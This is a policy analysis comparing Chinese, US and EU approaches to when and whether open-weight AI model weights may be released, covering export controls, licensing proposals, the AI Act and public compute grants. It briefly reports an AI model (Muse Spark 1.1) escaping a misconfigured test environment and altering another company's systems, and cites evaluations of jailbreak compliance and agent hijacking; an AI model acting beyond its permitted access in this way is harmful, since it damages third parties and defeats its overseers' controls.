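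- models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the class of data whose leak would do the most serious harm
- high-performance AI agents for highly sensitive settings, such as defence
- certain highly accurate systems for detecting faked content in data that crosses China's borders

The restricted entries include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, models trained on "important data" (a less sensitive class), some chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors.

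The restricted entry that matters most for open-weight models covers the core technology of large models, including weights, key copies saved during training, source code, architecture, and techniques for making training or use more efficient. A model is covered if it meets any of three tests: it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. The Straits Times describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on important data, but both law firms treat the data rule as a separate entry. On their reading, a model trained entirely on harmless public text could still need a licence.

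### The interim registration duty

The 40 additions are only a draft, but Announcement 48 created a duty that took effect the day it was published. Until the revised Catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the Commerce Ministry. The duty also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete on 16 October.

Four situations require registration:

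- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- authorising people abroad to use technology held in China
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller under foreign control
- anything else the ministry later specifies

Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of the second situation. An open-weight licence lets anyone in the world use the model, so publishing the weights would seem to count. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether they need to register.

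ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions of the Catalogue. It thinks the government wants better data before deciding what to license. Registration doesn't require the ministry's permission, so during this period the ministry learns about planned publications without formally ruling on them.

### What a developer can know before training

The draft has no equivalent of training approval. A developer can train any model, and the controls apply when the technology leaves China. It still matters to the developer whether it can tell before training that the finished model will need a licence, so the table sorts the draft's tests by that question.

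| Test | Can the developer know before training? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two trillion parameters | Yes | Almost nothing, because the developer chooses the size |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Mostly | The amount of post-training and which operations count |
| Core or important data | Partly | How officials would class some data, and whether the model repeats it |
| Cyberattack, vulnerability and agent thresholds | No | How the finished model performs |
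| Global top ten | No | Which rankings count and what rivals release |

The size test is the easiest to plan around. ChinaTalk, using figures from Epoch AI, lists four Chinese models since mid-2024 that meet it: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. In September Alibaba, which makes Qwen, announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so it already knows the draft rules would cover them. A developer could also stay just below the threshold, at 1.9 trillion parameters for example, without losing much capability.

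No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of it. One reason is that many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a small part of the network for each task. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses 95 billion at a time. The rule of thumb C = 6 × P × D, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, implies that it would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The size test therefore covers models that the compute test would miss for some time.

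The data test depends on choices the developer makes before training, but the classes of data aren't always clear. According to Mondaq, officials have spelled out what counts as important data in only some industries, with the car industry furthest ahead. The draft exempts a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and three other conditions hold: the data must not substantially improve the developer's core research ability in the relevant field, the developer must take the necessary security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its output. The developer can calculate the percentage before training, but has to test the trained model to see whether it reproduces the data.

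The top-ten test is the least predictable. Akin reports that it applies at the time of export. ChinaTalk adds that the ranking can concern overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities, and that the draft does not specify whose ranking counts. A fairly small model could make the top ten because it is popular. It could also drop out, and no longer need a licence on that ground, if a rival publishes something better before it is exported.

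A model is covered if it meets any one test, so a developer can sometimes know before training that its model will be covered, but can never be sure that it won't be. A hosted launch would provide some of the missing information. K3 reached the top of a leaderboard within a day, and under the draft a result like that could decide whether the weights need a licence. As in a deferred decision, the evidence would be about the finished model, but it would show quality or popularity rather than danger. Because safety is one of the possible rankings, a model could also be covered for being among the ten safest.

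### How the draft treats open-source technology

The draft rules do not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. K3's weights therefore need no licence, but any training methods and saved copies that Moonshot has kept private presumably could need one.

For restricted technology that isn't yet public, the ministry plans to make open-sourcing easier through "automatic licensing" and similar measures. In the ministry's answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a spokesperson said that such exports could essentially go ahead as soon as the exporter reports them. The deciding question for any arrangement is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The answers lead to different treatment of the same model:

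| How people abroad get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online service | Outside the controls |
| In a lightweight version on a local device | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese provider's own cloud abroad | An export, with automatic licensing possible |
| On a foreign customer's own infrastructure | An export that needs a licence |
| As newly published weights | An export, with automatic licensing planned |
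| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The proposal leaves hosted access alone, which makes sense because a developer can monitor and withdraw a hosted model. Its treatment of weights seems less consistent with the fact that withheld weights can be published later but published weights can't be recalled. A company that gives the weights to one foreign customer, under a contract that might forbid passing them on, needs an ordinary licence, while publishing the same weights to everyone would get the easier procedure. ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models are mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and the government also wants Chinese open models to spread, which may explain the difference. A developer refused permission for a private licensing deal might have a reason to publish instead.

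The easier procedure is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's security argument. The spokesperson justified the controls partly by the danger that non-state actors could obtain tools for attacking sensitive systems. AI that finds software vulnerabilities is in the restricted group, so a developer could seek automatic licensing to open-source it, and non-state actors could then download it.

Automatic licensing doesn't cover prohibited technology. If a new model met the thresholds for generating malicious code, its developer could not lawfully publish it, and would learn this only by testing the model after training. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that had this ability. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think that a technology's intended use may matter in addition to its performance.

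### Paperwork or a veto

The ministry presents automatic licensing as a formality. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an English-language article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the spokesperson as saying that such exports could proceed once registered. If so, a developer could set a release date before training and keep to it, as long as the model did not fall into the prohibited group.

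Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is less sure. He points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. The Foreign Trade Law provides for them in goods, where the government uses them to monitor trade, and the usual wait for imports is ten working days. If Moonshot had applied for such a licence on the day it launched K3, it would have received one around 30 July, three days after it published the weights, a delay most developers could accept.

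A refusal or an open-ended delay would do more harm. Colville recalls that the export controls on rare earths that China announced in April 2025 crippled international supply less because of the written rules than because the ministry was slow to process ordinary licences. He concludes that the ministry's priority seems to be to monitor open-source AI, not obstruct it, since open models are central to the leadership's AI strategy. But he thinks the two ministries have given themselves the means to delay, block or steer future releases.

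He uses DeepInfer to illustrate how far the draft might reach. DeepSeek published this software, which makes AI models run more efficiently, four days after Announcement 48. DeepInfer isn't a model, but the draft also covers techniques for speeding up models that meet one of the three tests. It supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which at the time ranked first for use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The draft doesn't say whether OpenRouter's ranking counts, although China's state media cite it as a measure of Chinese models' popularity abroad.

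Whether the system amounts to a veto depends on whether officials may refuse or suspend an automatic licence, and on what grounds. If they may not, the licence is only a notification, and the developer still decides whether to release the model. If they may refuse for any reason, the ministry would make a deferred decision after training and would not have to base it on a safety test. That possibility should be taken seriously because the ministry considered barring public release altogether in the July talks. Published grounds for refusal would bring the system closer to a conditional commitment, and a developer could consider them before paying for a training run.

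### After the consultation

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November 2026. Law firm notes published after that date, including Akin's of 20 November and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) of 3 December, still describe the additions as a proposal. Both notes treat the consultation as open, so the firms probably wrote them before it closed, and they are weak evidence of what the ministries have done since. The licensing rules and the easier procedure for open-source technology will apply only when a final Catalogue takes effect, and its terms may differ from the draft. Meanwhile, the registration duty continues.

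On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This supports the view that the registration duty is paperwork, at least for well-known companies in its first week. But the broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system works, and two successful registrations don't show what would happen to a model that officials didn't want published.

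The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. Companies can also respond to the draft by changing what they release and when. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology encourages developers to publish models above the thresholds before the rules become final. That would speed up the releases the government most wants to monitor and leave developers less time for testing.

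According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), the proposal wouldn't by itself require companies abroad that already use Qwen or DeepSeek models to stop, but it could affect their access to future ones. Shivam also cites Colville's view that the compliance work might delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers. Most organisations can't run a model of K3's size on their own machines, so many of them couldn't use it without those partnerships, even if its weights were free to download.

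## The United States: duties before training, licences after it, promised schedules

The United States does not require developers to register model weights, as China does, and they can generally publish a model without government permission. Since 2024, several proposals have been made to change this. A California bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on developers before they began training. A group of US senators wanted developers to obtain a licence after training and before deployment. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a free-market research institute in New York, proposed that laboratories promise regular open releases, each depending on a risk evaluation.

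### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) in February 2024. The version the legislature passed in August covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

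Before starting to train a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run, explain how the tests accounted for changes made to the model after training, and state when the developer would shut the model down. Once the model existed, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent this. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

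SB 1047 did not require state approval for either the training run or the release. The bill had the developer write the criteria and judge the results, required outside audits of its compliance each year from 2026, and let the state's attorney general sue it. This made the bill close to a conditional commitment that the developer drafted for itself.

Open developers nevertheless argued that the bill decided the release question in advance. They objected mainly to the shutdown duty. As introduced, the bill defined a full shutdown so broadly that it seemed to cover copies on other people's computers, which no developer can switch off. The duty applied before training, so on that reading a company that intended to publish a covered model's weights couldn't lawfully start training it.

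Lawmakers narrowed the definition in June 2024 to models under the developer's control, but the objection persisted. In August, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if they feared that someone might shut them down. By then the clause no longer applied to published models, so it did nothing to stop dangerous ones.

The other objection was that developers would be responsible for what strangers do with a model. A company that publishes weights would have to answer for modifications it can't see, while one that hosts its model would not. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes this argument against several state liability proposals. It adds that legislators and courts disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and that the customs they consult come mostly from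 closed developers. A developer unsure whether it could lawfully publish a model would have reason not to train it for publication, even if no clause forbade publishing it.

The August amendments partly addressed this objection. They moved responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million, and at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on fine-tuning a covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over the modified versions. OpenAI's researchers later tested gpt-oss against an attacker with a budget of several million dollars, and SB 1047 would have left a developer responsible for anticipating such an attacker. This duty was demanding, but the developer could have met it after training with a worst-case fine-tuning test, so it didn't settle the release decision before training.

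Lawmakers also removed a provision in early versions that let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capability. The provision would have been convenient for open developers, but it relied heavily on forecasts, the least reliable evidence available.

### The veto and its successor

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He described the debate as being about whether to base regulation on the cost and computation of training or on a system's actual risks. His message didn't discuss open models.

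Before training, an authority that approves training runs can judge them only by cost and computation, so it needs a second step after evaluation to consider actual risk. SB 1047 had such a step, but Newsom's veto message gave it little weight. His objection to the threshold is still reasonable, and Epoch AI's later comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 illustrates the problem with it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the shutdown duty and the prohibition on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on a new model before or when they deploy it. Because the law's definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, the reporting duty also covers open-weight releases. California moved the main disclosure about a model from the start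 of training to the model's release, and left the release decision with the developer.

### A licence between training and release

In April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for reducing extreme AI risks. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP that were either general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work. Under the framework, a developer would notify a federal oversight body before training and follow security standards to keep the weights from leaking. The developer would then need a licence to deploy the finished model.

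The licence would come in tiers. A low-risk model could qualify for open-source deployment, and a higher-risk one for limited public use or use by vetted customers. The body would consider only whether the developer had built in enough safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers.

This deferred decision has more than two possible outcomes, and the tiers may make it easier to carry out. A developer refused an open licence could still sell access to vetted customers, so it would recover part of its investment and have less reason to press the authority for an exception than if the authority could only allow or forbid the model.

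The framework's test suits hosted models better than open ones, because refusals and monitoring count as safeguards but protect little once the weights are public. To check whether a model belonged in the lowest tier, the body would have to test a version without those safeguards. It would also have to say whether it was judging absolute or marginal risk, because for a model like Muse Spark the first might lead to refusal and the second to an open licence.

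Romney, Reed, Moran and King, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, on 19 December 2024. It would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. It was introduced so late that it had almost no chance of becoming law, so its failure is weak evidence about the merits of licensing.

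AI Frontiers cites the low-risk tier as an example of precaution holding open models back. It would instead permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Under the senators' plan, a developer couldn't publish a model until it had shown that the risk was low, whereas AI Frontiers would put the burden of proof on the government. It accepts that regulators could, if necessary, require developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with a government institute and document the reasons for their release decision. The government would see the test results but couldn't veto the release.

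### Monitoring instead of restricting

NTIA's report, published in July 2024 between the senators' framework and the veto of SB 1047, advised the federal government not to restrict the publication of weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and keep the ability to act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting some models.

The advice followed from how NTIA counted risks. To count as marginal, a risk had to meet three conditions:

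- it had to be greater for models with public weights than for comparable closed models
- it had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the report's scope
- it had to come from future releases, beyond what already public models made possible

NTIA concluded that researchers could hardly assess such risks with the evidence then available. Most research on what these models can do tests ones that are already public, which reveals little about the next model. Many commenters, including Meta and Microsoft, supported the marginal approach. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told NTIA that the evidence didn't justify government restrictions.

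Under NTIA's advice, developers keep publishing weights while the government gathers evidence. Deferring the decision on a model would instead keep its weights private in the meantime. NTIA's approach preserves the government's option to restrict later models if evidence of danger appears, but not its option to keep private the models that produced the evidence.

That may be an acceptable trade while public models add little danger, and NTIA judged in 2024 that the case for restricting them had not been made. It becomes harder to defend as models improve, because a single release can do more damage. NTIA also warned that evidence for restricting weights might arrive only after release. This is a reason to test models beforehand, which monitoring alone doesn't guarantee.

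### Federal policy since 2025

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned NTIA's report. His administration's AI action plan, published that July, leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and calls on the government to support open models. CSET describes this as a shift for the United States and notes that China's action plan also calls for developing open models.

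In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme through which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told American companies that the programme would exclude open-weight models, including those of Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The programme gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, 30 days of early access to closed models for cybersecurity evaluation, Lena Park reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*. Tech Brew adds that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework.

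Under the exclusion, the government tests closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, but not open-weight models, although the irreversibility of publishing weights would suggest the opposite priority. Oddly, a company that intends to keep a model closed can expect a request for 30 days of access, while one that has already decided to publish the weights may expect none.

Practical reasons may explain part of this. The US government can't easily make Chinese companies submit models before release, and a test that applied only to American open models would delay them while their Chinese competitors went ahead. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of getting through the process. Some officials had nevertheless considered restricting open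 weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among those who objected, and in July Nvidia's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argued that prohibition was the wrong response to real risks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both kinds of model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that he opposes open weights because developers lose control of a model once its weights are published. This technical claim is correct, although Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with open models, so it would gain commercially from restrictions on them.

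An essay in Tech Policy Press argued against the exclusion, using Meta as an example. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and the model then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it began selling the model. According to the essay, it made no sense to let the newer Muse Spark 1.2 avoid such review merely because Meta planned to publish its weights.

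Congress returned to the subject in 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would turn much of California's SB 53 into federal law and replace state rules. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his commentary *AI #179 Part 2*, before he had studied the full bill, that it includes an emergency shutdown power and a licensing scheme that applies only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. One early critic accepted that the bill doesn't ban open models but feared that a regulator could later change the thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that no law can address catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it.

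The critic is concerned about timing as well as substance, because a developer could plan a training run under one threshold and find that it has changed by the time the model is ready. An authority could avoid this by fixing each run's threshold on the day training begins, but then it could not adjust the threshold in response to what it learned during the run.

### Export controls before publication

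Export controls could act on a model at several points before its weights are public, starting with the supply of chips for training. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that restricting that supply was the most efficient way to stop China from building more powerful models than the United States. It also proposed a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which lets a developer make a better model than its chips would normally allow. Both measures apply before a foreign developer has a model to release. Enforcement may be imperfect, though. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips.

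In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the trained weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Such a control can prevent a private sale or transfer abroad, but if published weights are exempt, a company can avoid it by publishing the model.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic went further by requiring a licence for foreigners to use hosted models. Lawyers have since debated whether access to a hosted model counts as an export. The question is easier for weights, because a person who downloads them receives a copy of the technology.

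If the government required a licence before foreign nationals could receive certain weights, a developer couldn't put them on a public website, since anyone can use one. Such a control would amount to a commitment to withhold the weights unless the government was willing to license worldwide publication. According to an analysis in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy open access without doing much about misuse inside the United States. The analysis recommends judging models individually. China's draft also treats publication as an export, but its planned automatic licence would let most releases go ahead.

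For models that American companies want to open, the best of these chokepoints, to use Khawam's term, comes after testing and before publication.

### A schedule in exchange for antitrust protection

The October 2026 proposal begins with a different concern, that American companies publish too few weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads there in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. Gupta, Fuller and Speer say developers can't plan around American releases because they are voluntary and irregular.

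Leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Just Security reports that company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis of laboratories' plans to slow development together.

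Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that a laboratory claiming a new antitrust safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, commit in return to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule "once those models pass independent risk evaluations". The laboratory would promise in advance to keep producing models fit for release, but would release each one only if it passed evaluation.

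Each release also has to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the intellectual property of existing firms. The authors think such models exist, but only within a narrow range. They cite a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best Chinese open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. An American open model a year behind the frontier on those tasks would be weaker than its Chinese rivals, while one two months behind would be stronger but would give attackers cyber capabilities they couldn't yet download.

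The first two requirements conflict less if the American model is better in ways that don't help attackers. A laboratory could compete on price, licence terms or reliability, and filter dangerous biology out of the training data. Chinese developers currently have an advantage on licences. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese models use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29 percent of American ones. The conflict remains difficult to avoid in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need the same skill.

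The memo also cites CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, whose most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. That comparison is useful for judging a product for ordinary customers but of little use for judging the danger of publishing weights, since attackers can also remove refusals from an American model if its weights are published. CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those built on American models is more relevant, because hijacking harms honest users who don't want to alter the model.

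### Could the evaluation stop a release?

The memo's wording gives the evaluation force, because a model has to pass before its release falls due. The Manhattan Institute's announcement, *New Policy Memo*, is looser. It would require laboratories to release models on schedule and "after independent testing", so a laboratory could comply by publishing a model that had failed its test. Legislation would have to follow the memo's wording to give the evaluation the same force.

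Other American proposals give a failed test different consequences.

| Arrangement | Who judges the model | What a bad result does to open release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer, subject to audits and lawsuits | Makes it unlawful if an unreasonable risk remains |
| Senators' 2024 framework | A federal oversight body | Leaves only a licence for narrower access |
| Voluntary federal review, 2026 | CAISI, for closed models | Nothing, because open-weight models are excluded |
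| Manhattan Institute proposal | Independent evaluators | Holds the release back until a model passes |

Evaluators with a formal right to fail a model also need enough time to evaluate it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. The institute concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations.

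The same weakness would matter for scheduled open releases. In the earlier worked example, with a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, testing gains 2.48 per model, while releasing a model untested after the same delay loses 12.8. If evaluators missed the deadline for about one model in six, and developers released those models anyway, the losses would cancel the gain from testing. A safer rule would delay the release when an evaluation is late, instead of letting the model pass automatically, and would either penalize the evaluator or give it more funding.

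The schedule helps evaluators in one respect, because they would face less pressure to approve any one model. OpenAI and Meta promised particular models, but a laboratory that owes a suitable model every six months, say, could replace one that failed evaluation with an older, smaller or more heavily filtered model. The evaluator could then reject a model without ending the programme. *Position* (2025), a paper that proposes requiring leading laboratories to publish small "analog" versions of their models, suggests what a substitute might look like.

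Unlike in the usual case, a laboratory might also want to fail the evaluation. According to the memo, the leading laboratories don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Such a company could submit an unfiltered model that it knew was too dangerous to publish, keep its antitrust protection and blame the evaluator for the missing release. A failed evaluation should therefore excuse a laboratory only briefly, and the laboratory should have to show that it prepared the model for open release from the start of training. Like SB 1047, this would impose a duty at the start of training, but the duty would be to keep open release possible.

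The obvious penalty for a laboratory that repeatedly misses its scheduled releases is to withdraw the safe harbour. That would also stop the cooperation against theft and cyberattacks that the government wants, so officials might hesitate to do it. A laboratory that expected them to hesitate could fall behind schedule with little risk of being penalised. The evaluation might therefore be easier to enforce than the promise to publish.

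## The European Union: notice around training, and public compute in return for open weights

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report their largest models to the European Commission, often while training is still under way, but lets them decide later whether to release the weights. EU funding rules can require that decision much earlier. In June 2026 the Commission awarded a large amount of time on public supercomputers to a consortium that had to promise an open model to win it.

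### Notice while the model is still training

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in August 2025. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. This threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047 and in China's draft export rules. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the EU threshold.

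Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model has met the threshold or the developer knows that it will. For example, a developer that plans a 90-day run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP knows when it books the processors that the model will cross the threshold, so the two weeks start then. Even if they started only when the model crossed the threshold, on day 45 at a steady pace, notice would be due by day 59, a month before training ends. The Commission's 2025 guidelines tell developers to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run starts.

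Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, explains that developers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because training takes a lot of planning and they allocate computing power in advance. It adds that early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because the measures needed to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out after release.

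The same asymmetry supports deferring the release decision, but the Act's response to it is more modest. Early notice lets the Commission prepare and start talking to the developer. It doesn't begin an approval procedure, and the developer can keep training without waiting for an answer.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission can reject the argument. A developer that files before training can support the argument only with its plans.

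The Act requires notice and, later, a risk assessment, but it doesn't make a developer choose between open and closed release before training. A developer can notify the Commission, train and test the model, and then decide whether to release the weights.

### Exemptions that end at the threshold

Developers of open-source models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or an information pack for companies that build on their models, and those based outside the EU don't need to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data.

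To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it makes companies with very many users ask for separate permission. Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose licence restricts some commercial uses, might fail this test whatever the model's size.

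The exemptions end above the threshold. Developers of both open and closed models must evaluate their models, including by trying to attack them. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The Commission can also place a smaller model in this group for other reasons, such as the number of businesses using it.

Open and closed models could receive different levels of scrutiny even if their legal duties are the same. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants the evaluators who work with the Commission's AI Office to develop methods specific to open-weight models. Otherwise, it warns, closed models might face rigorous checks while similarly capable open ones are released with little oversight.

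### The Code of Practice before publication

Developers can voluntarily sign and follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor misuse of a model that others run, so it encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code.

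For a model above the threshold, a developer that has signed the Code agrees to:

- adopt a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release
- test the model, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable under the criteria in that framework
- report the assessment to the AI Office when it releases the model
- protect the weights from theft until it either publishes or deletes them

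The last item removes an apparent contradiction, since nobody can publish weights and also keep them secure.

The framework usually exists before the model is finished, so the Code has some of the advantages of a conditional commitment. As under SB 1047, though, the developer writes the criteria and judges the result. It can also revise the framework while training continues. The developer reports to the AI Office but doesn't need its approval to release the model.

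The release plan affects the assessment too. The Code treats how a developer will distribute a model, and how easily others could remove its safeguards, as sources of risk. A developer can leave the decision open during training, but if it assesses the model only as a hosted service, it can't rely on that assessment to publish the weights later. A developer that wants to keep both options is better off testing for open release from the start.

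The reporting deadline is a weak point for open models. A developer acting in good faith can submit an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 working days later. The weights could therefore be public before the full evidence arrives, as with Muse Spark Open.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Recalling an open-weight model would remove only the official download.

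The rules apply to few of the people who modify published models. Under the guidelines, someone who changes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this. Criminals wouldn't file risk assessments even if the rules covered them, but the high threshold means that for most altered versions the Act requires only the tests the original developer ran before release.

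### BLOOM

Public computing power has also gone to a project that planned from the start to publish its model's weights. BigScience, a volunteer project of about a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. French public research bodies gave the project computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer near Paris. The team trained BLOOM on 384 processors from March to July 2022 and published the weights that July.

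BLOOM shows that public compute can lead to open weights, but it is only a loose precedent for requiring them. France offers free time on the Jean Zay supercomputer for open research if researchers agree to publish their results, which they can do in a paper without releasing weights. BigScience released BLOOM's weights because openness was the purpose of the project. A grant committee would have learned from the application what sort of release to expect.

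The promise to release BLOOM's weights carried little risk. By the usual rule of thumb, training the model on about 366 billion tokens took roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 4% of the level at which the AI Act now presumes systemic risk. BLOOM was also generally weaker than the best closed models of its time. Its good record therefore shows only that such a promise can work for a model well behind the frontier.

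BigScience tried to limit misuse through a licence that banned a list of harmful uses, but such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence explicitly prohibited this.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The EU's newer competition is much more ambitious. On 13 February 2026, the Commission and EuroHPC, the body that pools Europe's public supercomputers, launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. It offered a single winner up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), the model had to have at least 400 billion parameters and comply fully with the AI Act and with open-science principles, "including open weights and architecture". Applications closed on 13 April.

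On 19 June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium that the Italian company Domyn leads with Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. The Commission promises that the model will be "openly available" and will cover all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Six days later Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told Reuters that within a year the company would release a fully open-source and reproducible model that companies and governments could run on their own machines at no cost (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*).

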